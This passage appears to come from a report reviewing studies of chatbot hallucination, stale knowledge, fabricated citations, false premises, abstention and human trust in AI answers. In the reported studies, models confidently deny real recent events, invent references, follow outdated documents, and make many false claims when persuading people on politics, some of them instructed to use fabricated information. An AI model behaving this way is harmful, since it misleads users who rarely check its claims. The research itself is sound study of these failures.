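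Putting today's date in the system prompt helped much less. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province in 68–100% of their answers. Seven of 8 models never gave the old province alone when reasoning was on and the date was in the question.

Some of the old answers may be reasonable, because a question that names an abolished district could be asking about the old map. Phan and Nguyen therefore also asked about communes by their new names. Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 then named the new province first 85–93% of the time, so their earlier answers probably followed the wording of the question. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still gave the old province for 82% of the names that had also existed before the reform.

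A model can give outdated answers about a change even when it learned of the change in training. Phan and Nguyen suggest that text about the old map outweighs text about the new one, as in Cheng and colleagues' Wikipedia data, but they could not check this without access to the training data.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On 3 January 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in a raid on Caracas. Within hours, Brian Barrett, the executive editor of *WIRED*, asked several chatbots about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and blamed the confusion on sensational headlines and misinformation. Columbia Journalism Review reports that the training data for ChatGPT's model ended in September 2024.

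Perplexity, a search service built on language models, also rejected the premise, answering that Maduro remained president "as of late 2025" and that claims to the contrary probably came from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios. Maduro was president in late 2025, but that didn't support the denial, because the event in question happened in January 2026.

Both replies treat having no record of an event as evidence that it didn't happen. This is sometimes good reasoning. If US forces had captured a president in 2019, thousands of articles in the training text would mention it, so a model with no record of it could safely answer no. For an event after the cutoff, the training text contains no reports of it whether or not it happened.

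Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much this matters:

odds after = odds before × P(no record | it happened) / P(no record | it didn't happen)

Suppose that, judging by the question alone, there is a 10% chance that the event happened. For an event well before the cutoff, the chance of finding no record of it might be 1% if it happened and nearly 100% if it didn't. Finding no record then reduces the probability from 10% to about 0.1%, which justifies a flat denial. For an event after the cutoff, the chance of finding no record is 100% whether or not it happened, so the probability stays at 10%.

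A language model doesn't work through this formula, but its answer still has to reflect the difference. That is hard when the question gives no date, the model is wrong about its own cutoff, and its assumptions about the present come from old text. Training text helps little, because people who write "that didn't happen" have usually been able to check. A better answer from memory would have been that the model had no record of the capture and that its information ended in September 2024.

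This case also shows that a model can make few false claims on a test like FinDendro and still be overconfident elsewhere. On FinDendro, models were asked for a particular value and could say they didn't know. Barrett's question assumed the raid had happened, so a model could be overconfident by denying it, without inventing any details.

### The decision whether to search

ChatGPT and Perplexity can both search the web, and news organisations had already reported the capture. On 5 January, researchers at Columbia's Tow Center asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI probably had not retrained the model in two days. Columbia Journalism Review therefore blames inconsistent decisions about when to search, rather than old training data.

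Chatbots don't search for every question, because searching costs money and slows the reply. An automatic system called a router decides whether to search, based on the question's wording and context. Companies don't publish how their routers work. A router can wrongly treat the training data as sufficient, which is the same mistake as failing to detect a gap in knowledge.

Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer gave *WIRED* a different explanation, saying that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". According to *Columbia Journalism Review*, the system then devoted less computing power to the question and may have answered from old data. Users cannot see when this happens.

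The retest doesn't prove that routing caused ChatGPT's error. By 5 January far more had been written about the raid, and OpenAI could have changed something in the meantime. Gary Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, reports that ChatGPT seemed to be fixed a couple of hours after Barrett's question, and suspects a patch. Outside observers couldn't tell a patch from a different routing decision or better search results.

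Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, sees the episode as a sign that they are inevitably stuck in the past. That is true of a model without search. But by Barrett's account, Claude and Google's chatbot didn't make the error that morning, so a chatbot built on a language model can handle news that is only hours old.

*WIRED* described the false answers as expected behaviour for systems with a training cutoff, while *Columbia Journalism Review* called them a product defect because the companies advertise up-to-date search. The cutoff explains why the model had no record of the raid, and the missing or inadequate search explains why it still answered from its training data.

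Giving a model a tool may not be enough. Phan and Nguyen offered six models a tool for looking up today's date, with reasoning switched off and no instruction to use it. Five never used it. GPT-6-Luna used it for 29% of the questions but still gave the old province each time. Although the tool was not a search engine, the results show that models can fail both to look something up and to apply what they find.

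### News answers from assistants with search

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, is one of the largest international studies of chatbots' answers to news questions. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 shared questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its material where possible, and journalists reviewed 2,709 responses.

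At least one significant issue appeared in 45% of the responses. Problems with sources affected 31%, inaccuracy 20% and missing context 14%, and a response could have more than one of these problems. A true statement with no link to a source could count as a significant issue, so 45% is not the share of answers that were false.

Gemini accounts for much of the total. It had significant issues in 76% of its responses, mostly with its sources, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34%.

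The BBC had run a similar test some months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of responses with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37% in the BBC's own results. This suggests progress, but the BBC specifically used the free versions in the second round, so changes in the products tested may explain part of the drop.

Some of the worst results came from stories that were still changing. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of those about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. A death toll goes out of date within hours, so an assistant can find a genuine report and still give the wrong number. Significant issues also appeared in 40% of the answers about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, which is a question of judgement more than of news.

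The reviewers counted refusals but didn't record the assistants' confidence. Of 3,113 questions, including some added by individual broadcasters, the assistants refused to answer only 17 (0.5%), down from 3% in the BBC's first round. The EBU concludes that assistants have become more willing to answer, whether or not they can answer well. The low refusal rate is a concern because one in five answers had a significant problem with accuracy.

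## How the prompt and access to documents change the error rate

A chatbot's error rate depends on the subject and wording of the request, and on whether the chatbot answers from memory or from documents. Using documents also introduces different errors.

### Requests for a certain number or kind of source

*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* asked four models, without web search, for evidence on 144 academic questions, using five prompts for each. The basic prompt asked for a paragraph with five references. Three others each added one requirement: a range of publication years, a survey of related work with eight references, or a rule against claiming access to training documents. The fifth combined all three. The table shows the share of references that the study's software matched to a real work.

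| Model | Basic | Year range | Survey | Training-data rule | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% | 34.9% | 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 7.8% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

These figures are somewhat too low, because the software left about half of the references unresolved. When the researchers checked 35 of those by hand, 4 were real, 16 were fabricated and 15 remained uncertain.

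Of the requirements applied one at a time, the year range caused the largest fall in references that matched real works. Only 0.1% of GPT-4o's references gave a year outside the range, but hardly any of its references matched a real work. A model can easily write a year within the range, but to cite a real paper it has to know one from that period. All the ranges ended in 2025, and their median length was five years, so part of the fall reflects the models' weaker knowledge of recent work. A test with older ranges, such as 1995–2000, would show how much the restriction itself matters.

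Asking for more references doesn't seem to be harmful in itself. Claude Sonnet did better on the survey prompt than on the basic one, although the two small models did worse. The survey prompt changed the style of the text as well as the number of references. Xu and colleagues varied only the number, asking for 10, 20 or 30 references at a time, and found no consistent effect.

Strict citation requirements may also change which kind of error a model makes. *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Davis and Mahmoud, 2026) examined 36 academic-style documents written by Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references, while those written from unconstrained prompts more often made unsupported claims about concepts. The sample averages only nine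 documents per system, so one or two unusual documents could have affected the result. The pattern is plausible, though, because a model that doesn't have to cite anything can make an unsupported claim without inventing a source for it. Checking the references won't detect such a claim.

### False premises

A question can also contain a claim that is false or has no support. Madiraju (2026), in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, added such claims to school maths problems. One problem asked for a total in dollars but didn't give a price, so it couldn't be solved. When Madiraju added that Jones was born in Ohio, the model answered that the problem contained no financial information. When Madiraju instead added that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42.

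Madiraju tested four open models on 150 problems for each version of the claim. When the added claim was usable, the models were 8 to 30 percentage points less likely to point out that the problem lacked the necessary information, and 9 to 37 points more likely to give an answer. The gap in warnings was smaller for larger models, but it didn't disappear.

Accepting the price isn't necessarily a mistake, since "given that" often introduces an assumption. The experiment shows that models check a question less when it includes details they can use. A request to summarise "Smith's 2019 study of organists' hearing" likewise includes an author, a year and a subject, though the study may not exist.

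Models differ greatly in how often they make up answers to questions about things that don't exist. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) put 110 questions with false premises to a small model that runs on the user's own device. The model made up answers to 69% of them, compared with about 26% for a Gemma model and 13% for a Llama model. The on-device model wrongly declined only 0.7% of 150 answerable questions.

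False premises are also common in real questions. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used questions from a Reddit forum, about a quarter of which rested on a false assumption. The models answered these as fluently as the others. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5-7B whether the premises were sound, it gave questions with sound premises an average score of 0.93 and those with false premises 0.84. Asking the model to check would therefore have helped only a little.

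Models may be more likely to guess about obscure real things than about invented ones. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models short questions about invented artworks and papers, and about real ones that few people know. The models declined more often when the work was invented. They suggest that an obscure work leaves some traces in the training text, which encourage a guess. This fits Claude 3.5 Haiku's false answer about Andrej Karpathy, whose name it recognised.

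### Short answers and confident users

Correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests from the AI testing company Giskard, examined whether asking for brevity makes models less likely to correct one. The researchers gave 17 models questions based partly on satire and misleading posts, such as which country would send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. One model named Italy and made up a confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

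Each model answered under neutral instructions and under instructions to be brief. The instruction to be brief significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) suggests that a short answer leaves too little room to identify the false premise, explain the error and give the correct information. The test used misleading questions, so it doesn't show that a short answer to an ordinary question about a date is less accurate than a long one.

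Le Jeune and colleagues also varied how sure the user sounded about a false or controversial claim. Ten of the 17 models were significantly less likely to reject the claim after a confident opening such as "I firmly believe that" than after "Could it be true that". The largest drop was 15%. According to Dora, Anthropic's models and the largest versions of Llama resisted this pressure, so the effect isn't inevitable.

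### Permission to say "I don't know"

An explicit instruction to abstain can work very well. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested such an instruction on three OpenAI models, using 100 questions for which they had no evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100, and the older GPT-3.5-turbo on 62.

That test can't show whether a model abstains on the right questions, because a program that always abstained would get a perfect score. A second set of 50 questions included some that the models could answer. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini again avoided hallucination, but they abstained on 10% of the answerable questions.

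Offering "I don't know" as one of several options seems much less effective. *CLEAR* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the right answer in multiple-choice medical questions with a way to abstain. On difficult cases from a medical journal, GPT-5.2 chose this option about half the time when it was worded "None of the above", but only 25% of the time when it was "I don't know" and 20% when it was "I need assistance".

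When the answer choices included both "None of the above" and "I don't know", 17 models on average chose "I don't know" for 5% to 9% of questions, depending on which of the three question sets they were given, and answered 52% to 71% wrong. GPT-5.2 chose "I don't know" less than 1% of the time.

Adding an "I don't know" option sometimes increased errors. GPT-5.2's wrong answers rose by 3 points on the journal cases and fell by 2 points on questions from a US licensing exam. When it reasoned step by step, they fell by 6 points on the journal cases and rose by 7 on the exam questions. These changes are small and inconsistent, so they show only that offering the option doesn't reliably help, not that it is generally harmful.

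A model may also fail to act on its own stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models how many points they would lose for a wrong answer and let them abstain. The models kept answering as the penalty rose, and their average scores became negative on the harder tests. Telling them to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain changed almost nothing. Stating the penalty may therefore not be enough for every model, although GPT-5-mini did well under the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues proposed.

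### Warnings about missing clinical information

Most of these studies measure errors and abstentions. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, also recorded stated confidence. They asked five models 500 multiple-choice medical questions, first as written and then with three increasingly strong warnings. In the strongest, they warned that the information might be insufficient for a definite diagnosis and told the model to be cautious if unsure.

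| Model | Accuracy, no warning | Confidence, no warning | Accuracy, strongest warning | Confidence, strongest warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 82.8% | 80.9% | 83.6% | 79.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 90.9% | 80.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.6% | 90.1% | 68.2% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.0% | 90.8% | 75.0% | 89.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.8% | 98.7% | 49.6% | 97.1% |

The warnings didn't remove any information from the questions, and accuracy hardly changed, so a calibrated model had little reason to become less confident. Tahermazandarani and colleagues nevertheless see the small changes in confidence as a failure to take uncertainty into account. The clearer problem is that four of the five models were overconfident without a warning, by 12.5 to 48.9 points. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident.

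The warnings reduced confident errors in two models, although average confidence does not show this improvement. Wrong answers given with confidence above 80% fell from 24.8% of all questions to 16.2% for GPT-4o-mini, and from 18.0% to 13.0% for GPT-4o.

In a second test, the researchers replaced the right answer with an option saying there was not enough information. GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time and GPT-5 only 19.2%. The questions covered the same medical facts, but GPT-5's accuracy fell far more than its average confidence, which dropped from 80.9% to 69.1%. As a result, GPT-5 became overconfident by about 50 percentage points.

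The wording of the new option may have contributed. A model that can produce the missing answer has enough information and could reject the option for that reason. The CLEAR results support this explanation, since models chose "None of the above" more often than "I don't know".

### Errors that carry over in a conversation

A chatbot's prompt includes the earlier conversation, along with any mistakes in it. HalluHard tests models over three turns, in which a model answers a question and then two follow-ups written by a second model acting as the user. Every prompt asks for citations, and an automatic judge searches for the cited sources and checks whether they support the claims.

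On legal, medical and research questions, the share of unsupported claims rose in later turns of a conversation. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer appeared again later. Fan and colleagues conclude that models build on their own mistakes. Repetition probably explains only part of the rise, because most of these references did not recur and the follow-up questions may have been harder.

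On programming tasks, errors became less common in later turns. These conversations typically began with a broad request to build something and narrowed to fixing one function, which left fewer opportunities to invent code. A long conversation doesn't always make a chatbot less reliable, because the later questions can be easier.

Madiraju tested the effect of an early error more directly by giving a small model, Gemma-4-E2B, a partly finished solution to a maths problem with one number either deleted or replaced with a wrong one. When the change came late in the solution, the model still reached the right answer 97.9% of the time with the number missing, but only 34.5% of the time with the wrong number. It could have checked the number against the problem, but across the experiment it pointed out the error only 34% of the time.

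This study tested one model on mathematics rather than references, but it shows that an error in the prompt can do more harm than missing information. If a chatbot has given the wrong year for a paper, asking again in a new conversation may work better than asking a follow-up question, because the new prompt doesn't contain the mistake.

### What search changes

With search, a model can copy a paper's title, authors and year from the retrieved text instead of recalling them, so it should fabricate fewer citations. But it still has to understand and correctly describe what the paper found. It may misattribute a claim to the paper because it has only an extract, or because it attaches an accurate reference to a claim it remembers from elsewhere.

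In one example from HalluHard, a model cited a real paper about SimpleQA to support the claim that the test covers knowledge that changes over time. But the paper emphasises that the answers should not change.

Fan and colleagues counted errors in references separately from errors in content. The table gives their results for research questions, as shares of all the claims they checked. The middle column is the difference between the other two.

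| Model | Reference wrong or nonexistent | Reference correct but claim unsupported | Total unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search greatly reduced wrong references for both models. The number of misattributed citations hardly changed for GPT-5.2 and fell by half for Claude. As a share of each model's errors, misattributed citations rose from 63% to 88% for GPT-5.2 and from 54% to 76% for Claude.

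Part of the explanation is that many research papers are PDF files, which the models couldn't open from the search results. GPT-5.2 also found research papers more often, while Claude relied more on encyclopedic pages, which are easier to read and check. Claude's lower error rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it understands papers better.

An unsupported claim in this test isn't always false, because a true statement can have the wrong source. In a sample of just over 120 claims, the judge agreed with human reviewers on 97% of references but only 88% of decisions about content. The two reviewers agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions.

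Search didn't help in some fields. GPT-5.2's rate of unsupported claims on legal questions was 33.5% without search and 35.6% with it. On programming tasks, the share of Claude's answers with an invented package or function rose from 25.7% without search to 29.0% with it. HalluHard tests chatbots with a search tool, so its rates may not apply to research agents, which run many searches and combine the results in a long report.

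### Why GhostCite found no consistent benefit

GhostCite seems to contradict these results. When Xu and colleagues turned on the options for web search and step-by-step reasoning, the average invalid-citation rate rose from 52.7% to 54.8%. This increase doesn't show that search is useless for finding references.

The search options may often not have worked. For nine of the 13 models, the error rate changed by less than one percentage point, which would be surprising if those models had started to look up their references. Xu and colleagues used an outside service that may not have activated the companies' own search tools, whereas Fan and colleagues used the search tools that OpenAI and Anthropic provide.

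The average also depends heavily on two models. The rate rose by 18.7 points for ByteDance's small UI-TARS model and by 16.4 points for GPT-5. Without them, the average would have fallen by about 0.7 points. Xu and colleagues switched on search and step-by-step reasoning together, so their results can't show which caused the changes.

The prompt also required an exact number of references, so a model that found only six suitable papers when it had to give ten had to fill the other four places with something else.

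### Working from supplied documents

A user can also supply the documents directly. In 2025, researchers gave ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM (a Google tool for asking questions about a collection of documents) a reporting task based on 300 documents about TikTok lawsuits and policy in the US. ChatGPT and Gemini each hallucinated at least once in 40% of their outputs, compared with 13% for NotebookLM.

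NotebookLM runs on Google's Gemini models, so its lower rate probably comes more from how it handles documents than from the underlying model. The comparison counts outputs rather than individual claims, so a long output with one small error counts the same as one full of errors.

Few of the errors were invented names or numbers. More often, a tool described a source in a way that the documents didn't support or presented one person's opinion as fact. For example, if a court filing says that one side considers a law unconstitutional, a summary might state that the law is unconstitutional. The document is real and the quotation may be accurate, but the summary omits who made the claim.

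Models can do much better when the task is to find a single fact. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) asked five models about facts that were missing from the text they had received. None of the 5,760 answers contained an invented fact. The models also rarely agreed with a false premise that contradicted the text, doing so in at most 5 of 60 answers in any condition.

These results are compatible with the newsroom test. A model has a clear reason to decline to answer when a fact is missing, but summarizing involves many small decisions about emphasis and attribution, which the model can get wrong even when the text contains everything it needs.

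### Documents that are out of date

A document can support an answer and still be out of date. For about forty years, US courts deferred to federal agencies' interpretations of unclear laws under a doctrine called *Chevron*. The Supreme Court overturned it in 2024, but many older documents still describe it as the law.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 such reversals in medicine, law, software and online platform policies. They first asked each question without a document. If the model answered correctly, they asked again with a document that supported the old answer and counted how often the model then got the question wrong. The results therefore exclude facts that the model never knew.

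With a neutral prompt, an outdated document led a Llama model to abandon 30% of its correct answers and a Qwen model to abandon 37%. When the prompt told the models to follow the document, the figures rose to 66% and 75%. That increase partly reflects the instruction, so the neutral-prompt figures are better evidence that models rely too readily on old documents.

Being able to answer a question correctly without a document did little to prevent errors when a model was given an outdated one. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions correctly without a document, but with an outdated one it no longer gave the right answer to 74 of the 83 medical questions it had answered correctly. Models followed up-to-date documents 97–100% of the time, so they were generally good at using a document but poor at judging whether it still applied.

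To test whether dates would help, Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with a current date either before or after the reversal. Changing the date made little difference. But when the prompt also stated when the document's advice had stopped applying, the largest Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases. The largest Llama model switched in 47 cases when the information was in a sentence and in all 50 when it was in a table.

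The models could therefore apply an expiry date but rarely worked out for themselves that a document had expired. Old web pages usually don't include an expiry date, because their writers didn't know when the advice would change. Ahmed and colleagues also tried ranking newer documents higher in the search results, which reduced the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 points if the documents' dates were accurate.

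## Why invented citations and statistics are believed

Readers could catch most fabricated references by searching for the title, but often they don't. One reason may be that a precise detail normally means somebody looked it up. Checking also takes far longer than reading, and a fabricated reference looks just like a real one. Experiments bear on all these explanations, but few used false references or statistics.

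### What a precise detail tells a reader

Suppose someone quotes a statistic in conversation. To use invented numbers, suppose 90% of people who have looked up a figure state it exactly, as in "47.3%", while only 10% of people who are guessing do so and the rest say something like "about half". By Bayes' rule, hearing an exact figure multiplies the odds that the speaker looked it up by 90/10, or 9. If the odds were even before, the probability rises from 50% to 90%.

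A chatbot can write "47.3%" as easily when it is guessing as when it has learned the answer. If it gives an exact figure 90% of the time when it has learned the answer and 85% of the time when it hasn't, then seeing an exact figure raises the probability that it has learned the answer only slightly, from a starting probability of 50% to 51%. A reader who judges the chatbot as they would a person will still put that probability at 90%.

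A complete reference written by a person is good evidence that the paper exists, because inventing one takes more effort than copying a real one and could end the person's career. A chatbot can invent a reference with no more effort than it takes to recall one, so its references are weaker evidence.

### Links that don't support the answer

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, tested whether reference links make people trust an AI answer more. Their 4,927 American participants each read answers to nine questions on subjects such as gun control, vaccines and inflation. The text came from Google's AI-written search summaries and was the same for everyone, but only some participants saw it with links. All participants used 7-point scales to rate how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy it was.

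Links raised average trust by 0.091 points, a small effect that was statistically significant for only three of the nine questions when Li and Aral analysed them separately.

For seven of the questions, they also prepared a version with one faulty link, which was broken in five cases and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each participant in the group with links saw three of these versions, chosen at random. Trust in those answers was only 0.021 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

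This doesn't show that people would trust an answer whose references were all invented, because the other links still worked and the text didn't change. The measurement also can't rule out a fall of about 0.05 points, roughly half of what the links had added.

One of Google's original answers, to a question about government policy to fight inflation, included measures against deflation, such as tax cuts, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The inflation question was one of the three on which links significantly raised trust.

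Links did prompt participants to look more closely. Those who had them spent about six seconds longer on each question and clicked slightly more often. But participants whose first answer contained a faulty link trusted it about as much as the others did.

The participants didn't especially trust AI in general. They rated the same text slightly lower when they believed AI had written it, although this difference was no longer significant under one statistical check.

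### Sources, facts and statistics together

Besides links, an answer can include details such as facts and statistics. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) varied the amount of evidence in an answer. In the study, 304 Americans rated factual claims and opinions on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response. The less detailed responses contained one source, one fact and at most one statistic, while the detailed ones contained at least two of each.

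People were more likely to switch sides after a detailed response, and their beliefs moved about 3.7 points further towards the AI's position. They also said that detailed responses had influenced them more.

Sources, facts and statistics increased together, so the experiment can't show how much the statistics contributed. Every response to a factual claim was also correct. It is reasonable to be persuaded by more evidence when the evidence is real, and participants' accuracy on the factual claims rose from 63% to 80%.

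### Persuasion by the number of claims

In larger experiments on political persuasion, language models made many false claims. For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 UK adults and had 19 models try to change their minds on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after the conversation. The researchers then used a model with web search to judge the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and professional fact-checkers reviewed a sample.

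Each model received one of eight instructions at random, such as to use stories, appeal to moral values, or provide facts and evidence. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, shifting opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But it also made some of the most persuasive models less accurate.

| Model | Accurate claims, told to use facts | Accurate claims, other instructions |
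|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025 version) | 62% | 78% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 72% | 82% |

The number of false claims rose even more steeply than these percentages, because the models also made more claims. GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than 10 otherwise. That works out to nine or ten false claims instead of about two.

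Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the falsehoods themselves were persuasive. Once they took the total number of claims into account, having more inaccurate claims made no difference to persuasion. They also told one Llama model to use fabricated information, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use only facts. This was a weak test, though, because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

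*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters. The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words at a time and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had received extra coaching.

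Across the 13 groups in the study, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasion. The number of accurate claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that inaccurate claims also helped persuade people. The people being persuaded barely noticed the inaccurate claims. The correlation between a persuader's share of inaccurate claims and the feeling that it had "lied or made things up" was 0.05. The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

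Few people could have checked 37 claims. At two minutes each, that would take over an hour, but a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

These results concern political opinions, which can shift without anyone remembering or believing a particular figure. The relationship between accuracy and persuasion is also a correlation, since the researchers didn't randomly assign true and false claims. The effect on opinions faded from 12.9 points right after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later.

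### Impossible statistics

Few studies have tested invented statistics directly on human readers. The nearest equivalent, *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), tested AI models instead. The models weighed several sources, one of which sometimes supported its claim with figures that its described method could not have produced. Some of these figures were obviously impossible, while others took statistical training to recognise. The study compared these with plausible figures to see whether the models could tell valid statistics from invalid ones.

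A test on models can't show how people would react. To measure that, a researcher would have to give people the same answer with a real statistic, an invented one or none, and then ask them how likely the claim was to be true.

### Longer explanations

A chatbot usually explains its answer, and readers might use the explanation to judge whether the answer is right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 Americans could do this. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with a confidence score that was based on the model's token probabilities and hidden from participants.

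The table shows how well each separated right answers from wrong ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Model | Questions | AUROC, model's token probabilities | AUROC, readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | Short trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The token probabilities contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers. On the multiple-choice questions, readers also thought the models were right more often than they were. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50–63% right.

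In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. Long ones had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. Readers were more confident in answers with long explanations, and least confident when there was no explanation. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

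On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions, so their doubts did not make them more accurate. All three models are now old and these accuracy figures are out of date, but people still have to judge an unfamiliar answer from its wording.

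What the explanation argues for matters as well as its length. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) paid participants 25 cents for each AI answer that they correctly judged to be right or wrong, and measured

false trust = wrong answers judged correct / all answers judged correct

False trust was especially high when the explanation argued only that the answer was right, and lowest when it also gave reasons to doubt the answer. Chatbots typically give only reasons in favor of their answer unless the user also asks for reasons against it.

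People may also read a model's explanation instead of checking the source. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) studied people verifying information that an AI tool had extracted from documents. Some had the full source text, some the relevant passages, and some an explanation written by a language model. The explanations made checking fast, but people who relied on them were less likely to detect errors. An explanation comes from the same kind of system as the answer, so reading it is a much weaker test than opening the source.

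### Whether hedging helps

Plain wording may make people too confident, and hedges should reduce that confidence. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers were most confident in answers that began "I am sure", less confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and much less confident still in those that began "I am not sure".

The researchers then looked only at cases where the phrase matched the model's token probabilities, so that the wording was less confident when the answer was less likely to be right. In these cases, readers' estimates were closer to the models' real accuracy and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But the readers' own answers to the questions didn't improve.

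Hedging can also make people less willing to accept correct answers. Wu and colleagues wrote their responses in three tones, and every response to a factual claim was true. Hedged responses moved beliefs 10.6 points towards the AI's position, compared with 13.2 points for emphatic ones and 15.6 points for neutral ones.

The neutral tone, which was the model's default, had no hedges and no words such as "undoubtedly". So a chatbot doesn't need to sound especially confident to be believed. The debating experiments also suggest this, since the AI used fewer emphatic words than its human opponents and still persuaded more people.

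Wu and colleagues also cite two earlier experiments on hedging. In one, a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to rely on incorrect answers. In the other, people who saw a similar phrase were more likely to check the information themselves.

Other warnings reduce trust without prompting people to check. Li and Aral coloured parts of some answers green where a search had found support and orange where it had found contradictory evidence or nothing relevant. This lowered trust by 0.157 points, a larger effect than adding links had. But participants spent about five seconds less on each question and clicked less often. They may have dismissed the answer instead of investigating it.

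### People prefer an answer to a refusal

A chatbot can avoid inventing anything by declining to answer, but users dislike refusals. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 18 exchanges with an AI system to 599 people. They used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a true and a false answer to each question, and some participants also saw refusals.

People were most satisfied with true answers, then false ones, then refusals. They weren't completely fooled by the false answers, which they rated as less accurate than the true ones.

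People were more satisfied with a refusal when it came with an explanation, if the system refused only occasionally. Participants rated that system's other answers no more accurate than answers from a system that never refused, even though refusing sometimes could have made it seem more careful.

If the people who rate replies for post-training share this preference, their ratings will encourage chatbots to answer instead of declining.

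### Learning from a chatbot's mistakes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to distrust a chatbot that is often wrong. They used questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. In a preliminary test, students got only 47% right. Participants first answered the questions alone, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The researchers told some assistants to always argue for the right answer and others to always argue for the wrong one.

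When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to trust the helpful assistants 67% of the time and the unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without this feedback, they couldn't tell the two apart. The assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right.

These assistants had instructions to defend a wrong answer, which may make them more persuasive than a chatbot that gets a date wrong by mistake. But the need for feedback also applies to references and obscure facts. Unlike a cook who follows a bad recipe, someone who pastes an invented reference into an essay may never discover the mistake. If they don't, they will count it among the times the chatbot was helpful.

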